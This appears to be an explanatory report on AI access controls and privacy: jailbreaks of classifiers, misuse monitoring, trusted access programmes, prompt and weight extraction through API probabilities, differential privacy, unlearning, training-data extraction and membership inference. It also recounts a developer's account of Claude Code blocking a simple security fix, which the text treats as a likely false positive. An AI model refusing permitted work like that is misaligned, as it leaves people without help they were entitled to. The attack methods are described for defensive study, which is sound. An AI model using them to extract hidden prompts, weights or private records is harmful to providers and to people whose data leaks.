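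Attacks that get past classifiers often make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a graduate-level science test fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. They worry that attackers could find methods that do less damage, and the gap between the two results suggests that this worry is justified.

Partial success may also be of little use in a long project. Sharma and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process. The chance of getting ten detailed answers in a row is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But this calculation assumes the steps are independent and equally hard, and an attacker with expertise could fill in a missing step.

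Classifiers have so far delayed attackers only modestly. The one high-risk break of Anthropic's final system took about 30 hours to find, less than a normal working week. The number of attempts helps the defender more than the delay does. Testers made 198,000 attempts to find that break, and a real attacker who needed a similar number would give the defender many chances to notice, although spreading the attempts over many accounts would make the attacker harder to spot.

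The provider then has to look for evidence of misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation right after it replies. The assessment records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. Because Claude is both the model and the monitor, the method also avoids the speed gap between the two that Ball and colleagues' proof about prompts requires.

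On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, 10 million harmless conversations would produce 100,000 false flags, far too many to block but perhaps manageable as a ranked list for reviewers. Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. The 78% measures only agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't account for misuse that both miss.

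Detecting misuse after the model has replied works best when the misuse takes days or weeks, as a hacking campaign does. It does little when a single answer is enough to cause the harm. It also can't help with traffic that nobody monitors, such as the 133 million contractor exchanges that, according to The Next Web, ran without Anthropic's biological classifiers.

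## What do limits on access and on what the interface returns add?

Some interface controls limit who can use a model, how much they can ask of it, or how much of its output they receive. Unlike a classifier, these controls don't have to judge a request from its text.

### Checking the person

A request for working exploit code might come from a hospital's own security team or from someone who plans to extort the hospital. Anthropic said Fable 5 would block such high-risk dual uses "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors".

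Trusted access programmes are an attempt to build those controls. An applicant proves their identity and occupation, and the provider then relaxes some safeguards for that account. The table compares the tiers of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program with those of Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent, as of late 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is for | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Identity or business check, secure sign-in |
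| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks, exploit development | Proof of professional testing work, background checks |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Similar defensive work | Identity check; hardware key for individuals |
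| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attacks, exploit development | Separate approval, stronger verification |

For the higher tiers, Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent contract, report or client reference.

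Biology provides an extra reason to check who users are. Nobody can reliably predict what a newly designed protein will do, so a content filter has little basis for a decision. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the company's Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved scientists the Mythos model with biology safeguards designed for professional research. OpenAI's biology programme requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. This makes the institution partly responsible for vouching for its staff.

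Approval relaxes only some safeguards. Anthropic's cyber programme leaves the biology classifiers on and prohibits extortion and mass destruction of data in every tier. In OpenAI's Codex programming app, Daybreak is off until the user switches it on, so an approved team can do its ordinary work under the usual safeguards.

The vetting has to be good, because an attacker who passes it faces much weaker safeguards. Suppose 100 defenders and 100 attackers each ask Astra for a working demonstration of a security flaw, and the programme admits 90 of the defenders but only 5 of the attackers. At the completion rates OpenAI measured (92% with trusted access and 2.4% without), the programme raises the number of defenders who get a demonstration from about 2 to 83, but it also raises the number of attackers who get one from about 2 to 7.

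Those admission rates are invented, and few attackers would apply under their real names. Still, the example shows why providers can't rely on vetting alone. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect identity and use-case checks to prevent all misuse, and that it uses them alongside its other safeguards. Anthropic requires data retention by default so that it can monitor what approved users do.

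An attacker may also steal a vetted user's login. Anthropic therefore requires a second sign-in factor and makes customers replace their API keys (the passwords software uses to reach the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it prohibits long-lived keys even in its lowest tier. OpenAI requires individual members to have a physical security key, and turns off passwords and the usual email recovery for their accounts. A member who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account.

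### Limits on volume and on riskier accounts

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make in a given time. Testers found one high-risk break in 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's latest published classifier system. At 1,000 requests a day, a single account would need more than six months to make that many attempts, but 200 accounts could make them in a day.

Rate limits depend on accounts being hard to obtain in bulk. Anthropic says that people who copy its models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts. Identity checks make each extra account harder to get, and rate limits mean an attacker needs more of them, so the two controls are more useful together. Neither helps much when one answer is enough to cause harm.

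Providers can also vary safeguards according to an account's history. OpenAI has made Astra refuse more for accounts it considers higher risk. It has also widened the context that its monitoring covers for these accounts, which can help catch someone who spreads a task over several conversations. But a security researcher's history can look a lot like an attacker's, and a researcher whom OpenAI wrongly considers higher risk might never find out why the model has become less helpful.

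### What vetting costs the applicant

The first drawback is delay. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It has no target for Specialized Access. A hospital that applies only after it discovers a break-in could spend the most critical days of its response waiting for a decision.

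Applicants also hand over sensitive documents. Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a passport or other government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company Persona runs the checks, and Anthropic uses the data only to confirm who people are. OpenAI also requires a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

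*Fuck your AI safeguards* (techtipsy, 2026) describes one developer's frustration with these limits. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, found a security flaw in the developer's own product, but the safeguards then stopped work on what should have been a one-line fix. The developer objected to the wait, the passport requirement and the data retention, and pointed out that criminals don't have to apply for anything. An open-weight model, GLM 5.3, eventually confirmed the flaw and helped fix it.

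This is one angry account, and some of it concerns mistakes that Anthropic is trying to reduce. Anthropic says that anyone may use its generally available models to review code and patch known issues, so the block on a simple fix was probably a false positive. But the developer also wanted to test whether published exploits would work against the product, legitimate work that looks exactly like an attack. For that work, the developer did have to choose between the application and another company's model.

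Some people can't get access however long they wait. Individuals can't apply for Anthropic's two higher tiers or for Daybreak Red. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. In September, OpenAI said Daybreak Blue members would get access to Astra for advanced security work after an initial group of testers, but in late November the standard safeguards on Astra still applied to them. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for other researchers.

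According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic may reject an organisation if someone could divert the model's abilities to another purpose, or if the organisation could be compelled to give others access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are sensible but have little to do with the applicant's honesty. A hospital rejected because of its country may face the same attackers as an American one and have to defend itself with a weaker model.

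### Why probabilities reveal more than text

An interface can also reveal too much to authorized users. Some interfaces return the model's next-token probabilities along with the text, and programmers use these probabilities to estimate how confident the model is in an answer. A full list gives a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens or more.

The text shows only which token the service picked. The full list also gives the probability of every token it didn't pick, and anything in the context can shift those probabilities slightly. Suppose the hospital's hidden instructions tell the assistant never to discuss a certain drug trial. A reply about parking might read the same with or without that instruction, but the probabilities of words like "trial" and "placebo" might differ.

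In *Language Model Inversion* (2023), Morris, Zhao and colleagues measured how much of a prompt someone could recover from these differences. They trained a second model to reconstruct the prompt from the list of probabilities for a single next token. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, it recovered 27% of prompts exactly and averaged 78 out of 100 for token overlap. They also showed that hiding most of the list was not enough if customers could adjust individual tokens' scores, because the effects of the adjustments revealed the hidden probabilities.

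Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, combined the probabilities from many successive tokens. Their method recovered 2 to 3.5 times as many exact prompts as earlier methods. In one test, the share of prompts recovered exactly rose from 17% to 60%.

Withholding the probabilities makes a hidden prompt harder to recover but doesn't make it secret. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) reconstructed hidden prompts from the text of ordinary replies. Anthropic publishes its standing instructions for Claude and doesn't consider techniques that reveal them to be cybersecurity risks. The hospital could take the same view of its instructions, as long as they contain no passwords or patient details.

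### How outputs can reveal part of the weights

The probabilities also contain information about the model itself. In its last step, a language model multiplies its hidden state h, a list of d numbers, by a fixed matrix W with one row for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary. The result, z = Wh, gives every token a score, which the model converts into a probability. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state, with v perhaps 100,000 and d a few thousand.

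A few thousand numbers therefore determine all 100,000 scores. Imagine a model with three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, a and b, where the scores are a, b and a + b. Anyone who sees a few lists of scores will notice that the third score is always the sum of the first two. If each list is a point in three-dimensional space, all the points lie on one plane. In a real model with v tokens and a hidden state of d numbers, the points lie in a space of at most d dimensions inside one with v dimensions.

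Someone who collects more than d lists can normally find d by counting the dimensions the lists fill. The space they fill also determines W up to an unknown invertible d × d matrix G, so the collector recovers WG rather than W itself. Probabilities are nearly as useful as scores, because their logarithms equal the scores minus one constant per list.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this idea on commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. For less than $20, they recovered the whole final matrix of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that their hidden states had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. They also found the hidden state size of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but left it out of the paper at OpenAI's request, and estimated that recovering that model's matrix would cost less than $2,000. The final layer can't generate text without the others, so the attack didn't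 produce a working copy of any model. But it was the first to extract exact information of this kind from a commercial model through its public interface.

OpenAI and Google responded by changing their interfaces to make the attack harder. As one defence, Carlini and colleagues discuss stopping customers from adjusting token scores and seeing probabilities in the same request. They also found versions of the attack that work without probabilities but need many more queries, so these restrictions, like rate limits, mostly make the attack harder to carry out.

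The restrictions also have a downside for honest customers. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently used the same property to estimate that GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden state has about 4,096 dimensions. They note that each model's outputs occupy a distinct space, which identifies the model like a fingerprint. A hospital that had carefully tested its assistant could use this to check whether the provider had since changed the model, but only if the interface returned enough probabilities.

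More recent restrictions concern the model's written reasoning, which is valuable for distillation. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's earlier thinking. Such edits were a publicly documented way to extract the thinking. Existing accounts keep the old behaviour until future models arrive, when a few customers will have to change their software. Anthropic has a commercial interest in preventing copies, but it also cites the safety risk that someone could release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards. However, distillation can also use ordinary replies, which no provider can withhold.

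### When anyone can download the weights

All these controls work only when requests go through the developer's interface. A person who runs a downloaded model can see every probability and hidden state, and is not subject to the developer's account checks or classifiers. Companies that host open models for others can add their own checks, but customers can move to a host that has none.

Hardware is the main remaining practical obstacle. A model with a trillion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter. That is too much for an ordinary laptop, but people can rent suitable machines by the hour.

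Much of the case for open weights comes from the drawbacks of restricting access described above. People can use a downloaded model without sending a passport, and no provider or government can cut off a copy they already have. When Anthropic suspended both of its new models for everyone in June 2026, a hospital that depended on them had to switch to something else, whereas one with its own copy of an open model would have been unaffected. Open weights also make safety research easier. Morris and colleagues tested prompt recovery on Llama 2, and Qi and colleagues used open models to discover how shallow refusal training was.

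The main argument against publishing a model's weights is that if the model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can't recall it or ban the people who misuse it. The refusals trained into the weights are also easy to remove.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that people should judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of existing technology. They found that research at the time was too limited to measure that risk for most kinds of misuse. Marginal risk seems the right test, but it varies by model. An open model that only matches older open ones adds little risk, while one that matched Mythos 5.2 would give everyone abilities that Anthropic now reserves for vetted users.

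In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months in 2025. In late 2026, the best open models, which are Chinese, are still some months behind the strongest closed ones. The gap in cyber or biology skills may differ from the general one. If the gap in these skills is about six months, restricting access to a closed model keeps an ability from most attackers for about that long, until they can download an open model with similar ability.

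That is still useful if defenders spend the time using the stronger model to find and fix flaws. A two-week review takes up only a small part of a six-month lead, but an organisation that both Anthropic and OpenAI turn down gets no lead. A wider gap gives vetted defenders more time to prepare, but it also makes everyone else wait longer for a model of similar strength.

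## What do private training methods guarantee, and what do they leave out?

Access limits mainly address misuse. The hospital also has to worry about exposure, and some of the leaked personal information may come from the model itself. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its assistant on 50,000 old letters to improve its summaries. Every letter then has some influence on the weights, and years later the assistant might repeat part of one to somebody who should never have seen it.

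The strongest privacy safeguard during training is differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one training record can affect the model's behavior. Developers can also clean the data before training or try to remove a record's influence afterwards. None of these methods protects information that users enter in prompts after training, such as a letter pasted in by a nurse.

### The formula and its two parameters

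Let D be a set of training records and D′ a neighbouring set that differs from it in one record, such as one patient's letter. Training involves random choices, so a training method M can produce different models from the same data. Let S be any set of possible results, for instance all the models that would complete a sentence about the patient's sister with her correct diagnosis. The method is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

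Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

As *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (2025) explains, ε (epsilon) limits how far the results of training with and without any one record may differ, and δ (delta) is the probability that this limit fails. Developers make δ tiny, so most of the protection depends on ε. If both were zero, no record could affect the results, so the model would learn nothing from the data.

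Because ε is an exponent, small changes in it matter a lot. The factor e^ε is about 7.4 at ε = 2 and about 2,981 at ε = 8. If a model trained without the letter had a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving the sister's diagnosis, adding the letter could raise that chance to at most about 1 in 1,350 at ε = 2 and nearly 30% at ε = 8.

The formula also limits membership inference, or working out whether a given record was in the training data. According to *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), the true-positive rate of any such test is at most e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. At ε = 2, a test that wrongly flags 1% of records that weren't in the training data can therefore detect at most 7.4% of those that were. At ε = 8, the formula gives 2,981%, which is no limit, and it only restricts tests that wrongly flag fewer than about 1 record in 3,000.

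That is a little awkward, because the same paper describes ε = 8 as the setting researchers commonly report for private fine-tuning. But the limit has to hold for the worst possible dataset and for an attacker who already knows every other record, so real attacks probably fall well short of it.

The guarantee also applies to each record, and one person may have several. If the hospital protects each letter at ε = 2 and a patient has four letters, the limit for that patient can rise to ε = 8, and δ grows too. To give every patient the same guarantee, the hospital would have to group the letters by patient before training and limit each group's influence.

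### How DP-SGD limits one record's influence

Ordinary training uses a batch of examples to calculate a gradient, which gives the direction and amount to change each weight to reduce the model's errors. The usual private version, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), calculates a separate gradient for each example and clips it, shrinking any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C. If C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.5 doesn't change. Clipping limits how much any one example, however unusual, can change the weights in one step.

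The algorithm then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to the total, and divides by the batch size B:

update = (1/B) · [Σ clip(gᵢ, C) + noise], where the noise for each weight has standard deviation σC

Every update can reveal a little about the batch, so the developer keeps a running total of the privacy loss. The algorithm picks each batch at random, which reduces the loss because an observer can't be sure that a given record was used in a given step. Training has to stop when the total reaches the chosen ε.

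Google's technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained for 100,000 steps, with batches of about 518,000 examples and a σ of about 0.61. In any single direction, one example can contribute at most C, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.61C, so the example's effect is hard to detect. A pattern shared by one example in a thousand can contribute up to 518C, which is far larger than the noise. The model therefore learns what many examples have in common and very little that is specific to one.

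The noise affects every weight, though, so across a billion weights its total length is about 0.61C × √10⁹, or roughly 19,000C. This helps explain why Google found that private training works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than a developer would otherwise choose.

The protection requires nothing more after training. Anything calculated from the privately trained weights has the same guarantee, so it still holds after a million replies, or even if someone downloads the model.

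### What VaultGemma knows and doesn't know

Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy from the start, with ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The researchers tested for memorised text by giving the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages and checking whether it continued with the next 50. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes that this is the common test. The researchers found no exact or approximate matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model without private training had memorised a detectable amount.

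In the announcement, also called *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model responds essentially as if it had never been trained on that sequence, but if many sequences contain the fact, the model can generally supply it. This is useful for facts like the capital of France, but it can expose someone whose illness comes up in dozens of forum posts. Google's data pipeline could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. For a short document with seven copies, the limit could rise to ε = 14, where the factor e^ε is about 1.2 million.

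VaultGemma is also much weaker than a model trained normally. It scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 39.8% for the similar-sized Gemma 3 1B. Google says VaultGemma is about as useful overall as non-private models from five years earlier.

Many developers therefore apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune. Google has done this internally with models of several billion parameters, according to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software it used. The VaultGemma report warns that this can create a false sense of security, since the model may already have memorised personal information during pre-training, which private fine-tuning doesn't erase. Private fine-tuning would protect the hospital's old letters, but not anything the original developer collected from the web.

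Private fine-tuning can also make a model less truthful. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, then asked it to write articles on topics from that set. They used an automated check to measure the share of correct claims.

| Fine-tuning | Correct claims, AI topics | Correct claims, science topics |
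|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Without differential privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Most of the AI topics were newer than GPT-J's original training data, so the model could not have learned about them before fine-tuning. On these topics, fine-tuning at ε = 8 did not improve on the model without fine-tuning. The differences are small, and for AI topics at ε = 16 the drop was not statistically significant when the researchers averaged by topic. But human reviewers saw a larger effect. Among the better articles, they found support in the source text for 54% of claims without differential privacy and 32% with it at ε = 16, the looser setting.

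When a private model had failed to learn rare facts, it generated false ones instead of leaving them out. Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise added in private training spreads probability over more possible next words, which makes wrong words more likely. In a summary of a patient's history, a made-up detail could do more harm than a missing one.

### Cleaning the data and removing records

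Deduplication, or deleting repeated copies of the same text before training, takes much less computation than differentially private training. Models memorise repeated text more readily, so deduplication removes some of the most likely leaks. It also strengthens the protection differential privacy gives, because a guarantee for one record protects a person better when their text appears in only one. But deduplication offers no guarantee for the copy that remains, and it can easily miss two letters that describe the same illness in different words.

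Developers also filter out personal data. Google trained VaultGemma privately and also removed certain personal information from its training data. A hospital could similarly delete names, addresses and record numbers from its letters. Ramesh and colleagues note that simple anonymisation doesn't protect people enough. For example, a letter about "my sister, who runs the village pharmacy" identifies her without giving her name. A filter strict enough to delete every such clue would probably delete much of what the assistant needs to learn from.

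If a patient later asks the hospital to delete a letter, the hospital can easily remove it from its files but not from a model trained on it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, explain that nobody can find one training example in a model's weights and cleanly delete it. The reliable method is to remove the letter from the data and train a new model. Repeating the hospital's fine-tuning might take a few hours, but repeating a large model's pre-training is often prohibitively expensive. Some methods reduce the amount of retraining, but they only work if the developer used a special training process for the original model from the start.

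Most unlearning methods for language models suppress the unwanted output, through further training or a filter, but leave the original information wholly or partly in the weights. Bogen and colleagues argue that this may be enough for some legal purposes, but not where a law requires removing the data itself.

Even complete removal doesn't guarantee that a model will never produce the information. A model can generate a phone number after its developer has deleted every record containing it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Bogen and colleagues also describe a user who enters public details about a person whose records the developer has removed. The model combines these details with what it learned about similar people and correctly infers something about the person's health. The filtered models in O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test also relied on information in the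 prompt.

Unlearning is still worth doing when someone has a right to have a record deleted, but it doesn't justify promises about everything the model might output afterwards.

### Why the guarantee stops at the prompt

A model's reply depends on its weights and its prompt, but the definition of differential privacy only covers changes to the training set, from D to D′. A nurse's new letter, given to the finished model as input, is in neither set, so the definition doesn't limit how much of the letter the model can repeat.

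For example, a program that ignores its training data and repeats whatever the user types would produce the same output whether the developer trained it on D or D′. It would therefore satisfy the formula with ε = 0 and δ = 0, the best possible score, but it would also reveal the whole prompt to anyone who sees the output.

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) tested whether someone with only a hidden state from a model trained with DP-SGD could pick out the passage that produced it from a set of candidates, by looking for the closest match. Bell fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million parameters, on 8,000 Wikipedia passages, using DP-SGD at ε = 2, 4 and 8. Bell then gave each version 1,500 new passages and recorded the hidden states about halfway through its layers.

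The best match was the right passage in every case at all three settings (top-1 accuracy of 1.000). Making the training more private by reducing ε from 8 to 2 gave the new prompts no measurable extra protection.

The test was fairly easy for the attacker, who only had to recognise a passage rather than reconstruct it, and the model was tiny by current standards. But the same reasoning applies to larger models, because DP-SGD was never meant to protect prompts. Bell also cites a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that, in models of this type, two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state. A hidden state is therefore close to a complete record of the user's text, and whoever stores it should treat it like the text itself.

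Developers could try to apply differential privacy to the prompt by randomly altering it, so that the altered text might have come from many different originals. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) describes why this is difficult. With training data, neighbouring datasets differ by one record, but nobody has a good definition of neighbouring prompts. The number of words two letters share, for example, does not reliably show whether they describe the same patient. The alterations also damage the text. If they turned one drug into another, a summary of the letter would mislead the nurse.

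### Extracting memorised text from deployed models

Differential privacy works well for the risk it addresses, but its drawbacks may lead a developer to use it weakly or not at all. The model can then leak training data in ordinary use.

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction. A model has memorised a piece of training data if its weights encode that piece in some form. Extraction occurs when the model reproduces the piece in its output. Not all memorised text is extractable. Researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, to count it as extraction, because shorter matches can be coincidences.

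In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted word-for-word training data from an early version of ChatGPT. Refusal training and filters have improved since then, but Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues showed in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) that extraction was still possible. In August and September 2025, they tried to extract copyrighted books from four commercial models. They measured how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they recovered in the best run for each model, counting only long, nearly exact matches.

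| Model | Share of the book recovered | Needed a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a fair ranking. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven copyrighted books, recovered 10% or less. A famous novel is also a poor stand-in for a patient's letter, because the novel is copied and quoted all over the web, and a letter that appears once in the training data is much less likely to be recoverable. The study does show that the safeguards on these products didn't reliably stop them from outputting memorised text. The models are old, and newer ones may do better.

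Refusal training can also hide memorised text without removing it. Cooper describes earlier experiments in which fine-tuning ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service made it reproduce pieces of *New York Times* articles from its original training data. Testing only the released model could therefore underestimate how much it has memorised.

Some of the alarming figures are unreliable, though. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper points out that this measure counted matches as short as five words, pooled from 100 attempts at every excerpt, and that the prompts contained detailed summaries of the same excerpts. Without a comparison on books the models had never seen, nobody can tell how many matches occurred by chance. Cooper accepts that some of the longer matches, which ran to hundreds of words, were genuine.

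### Why is blocking exact repetition only a partial fix?

A provider can use a filter that compares each reply with the training data and blocks any long match. This helps against plain copying and doesn't require changing the weights. But *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) showed that such a filter is easy to get around. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had one, but it let through memorised code with superficial changes, such as different variable names. Copilot sometimes made these changes without being asked.

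Exact wording matters even less for personal information, because a reply that paraphrases a letter reveals the diagnosis just as well as a quotation would. To block all its old letters, a hospital would also have to keep a searchable copy of them beside the assistant for the filter to compare replies with.

### Who was in the training data?

Sometimes a record's presence in the training data reveals private information. If an addiction clinic fine-tunes a model on its patients' letters, anyone who can show that a certain letter was in the data learns that its author was a patient there.

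It is hard to tell whether a particular text was in a model's pre-training data. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Privacy* that existing attacks do no better than guessing when tested carefully. Some earlier attacks succeeded because the tests compared older texts with newer ones, which an attacker could tell apart without using the model. Pre-training usually includes each text only once, among a vast number of others, so one text leaves little trace. Du and colleagues caution that newer attacks, which combine evidence from whole documents or use hundreds of comparison models, are becoming more effective.

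Fine-tuned models are much more exposed, because their datasets are smaller and training often goes through them several times. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, January 2026) introduced an attack called EZ-MIA. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the right next word in a training text, even where the model would still choose a different word, and EZ-MIA exploits this. Earlier attacks averaged over the whole text and lost much of this signal.

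On GPT-2 with text from Wikipedia, EZ-MIA detected 66.3% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The best earlier attack detected 17.5%. At the same false-positive rate, private training at ε = 2 would have capped detection at 7.4% for any attack, including future ones. At ε = 8, the corresponding bound alone would not have ruled out 66.3%.

The fine-tuning method greatly affects how many training records can be detected. LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, cut detection on a set of news articles from 82.6% to 1.5% for GPT-2 and from 99.0% to 17.6% for Llama 2. The hospital would probably choose LoRA anyway because it is cheaper. But LoRA does not guarantee privacy. On another set of news articles, EZ-MIA still detected 46.7% of the training records for Llama 2 fine-tuned with LoRA.

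In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) also found leaks after LoRA training on medical exam questions. Given one training record and one outside record, their best attack on Llama 2 ranked the training record higher 77.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tried differential privacy as a defence, but it reduced the model's usefulness too much. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training, reduced the leak while keeping the model useful.

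To run these attacks, an attacker needs the text of the record, the original model, and either the fine-tuned weights or an interface that returns token probabilities. Nurses who see only the assistant's replies couldn't run EZ-MIA, so withholding probabilities also helps against these attacks. The risk is greatest for an organisation that publishes its fine-tuned model.

The tests also used equal numbers of training and outside records, which makes a positive result look more reliable than it would be if few candidates were in the training data. If only 100 of 100,000 candidate letters were in the training data, EZ-MIA would, at the same rates, flag about 66 of them correctly and 999 others wrongly, so only about 6% of the flagged letters would have been in the data. A positive result would be much more informative to an attacker who already suspected one particular person.

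### Adding privacy while the model writes

DP-SGD has to protect against someone who holds the weights, but most customers see only the model's replies. A provider could instead protect the replies as the model produces them, which is called private prediction. The drawback is that every reply uses up some of the privacy budget, whereas private training uses none after training ends.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, found a way to make this loss very small. They form 128 subsets of the private data, with each record in exactly 64, and use each subset to fine-tune a separate small add-on for the same public model. They choose one subset at random as the real one, and the secret to protect is which one they chose.

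For every token, the public model proposes a list of candidates and each of the 128 versions votes for one. If they all agree, the vote doesn't reveal which subset is real, so the system can release the token without noise. Otherwise, it adds noise to the real version's vote in proportion to the disagreement. The vote is unanimous for most tokens, so most of the text needs no noise.

The researchers prove that T tokens reveal at most bT of information about the secret, where b is the budget per token. With b = 2⁻³² and a million tokens, bT is about 0.00023. A standard inequality then implies that an attacker who would otherwise guess correctly half the time whether a record was in the training data can improve by at most √(0.00023/2), or 1.08 percentage points, to 51.08%. In tests with GPT-2 Small, the system kept 74% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning.

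This is a good tradeoff, but the guarantee is narrower than that of differential privacy. It depends on the random choice among 128 known subsets instead of holding for every possible dataset, and it would fail if the add-ons leaked. Running 128 versions of a large model for every token would also require a lot of computation.

The guarantee doesn't keep the content secret either. The researchers forced some versions of the system to memorise a planted phrase. These versions produced the phrase at about the same rate whether or not it was in the real subset, so an observer couldn't tell from the output whether it was. If the phrase were a patient's diagnosis, that uncertainty would do little to protect the patient's privacy.

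### Which exposures does each training method cover?

The table assumes private training with a small ε, such as 2, and one record per person. Unlearning is never rated above "partly covered", because someone first has to identify the record, often after the model has been in use for months. The table leaves out private generation because it works at inference time. The last four rows concern information that reaches the model after training, or that the model infers about people it did not learn about in training.

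| Exposure | Differentially private training | Deduplication and removal of personal data | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word text from one training record | Covered | Partly covered | Partly covered |
| Whether a record was in the training data | Covered | Partly covered | Partly covered |
| Private facts that recur in many training records | Partly covered | Partly covered | Partly covered |
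| Pre-training data, if only fine-tuning was private | Not covered | Partly covered | Partly covered |
| Inferences about people who are not in the training data | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Prompts, retrieved documents and stored memory | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Hidden states computed from a new prompt | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Logs, and the timing and size of network traffic | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

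## What can a model disclose about people who are not in its training data?

A model can disclose private information about people who are not in its training data by repeating its input or drawing inferences from it. For example, a nurse might paste a letter containing the diagnosis of a patient's sister into a hospital's assistant. The model could repeat the diagnosis to someone who shouldn't have it. Even if the letter gave only clues, the model might infer the sister's illness or identity. Differential privacy limits only what a model reveals about its training records, so it prevents neither kind of disclosure.

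### When is a disclosure wrong?

A hospital can properly send a patient's medication list to a heart specialist but not to the patient's landlord. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, published in 2004, explains why. As *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) summarises it, whether information should be shared depends on people's social roles, the purpose and the norms of the setting, rather than on a simple division between public and private facts.

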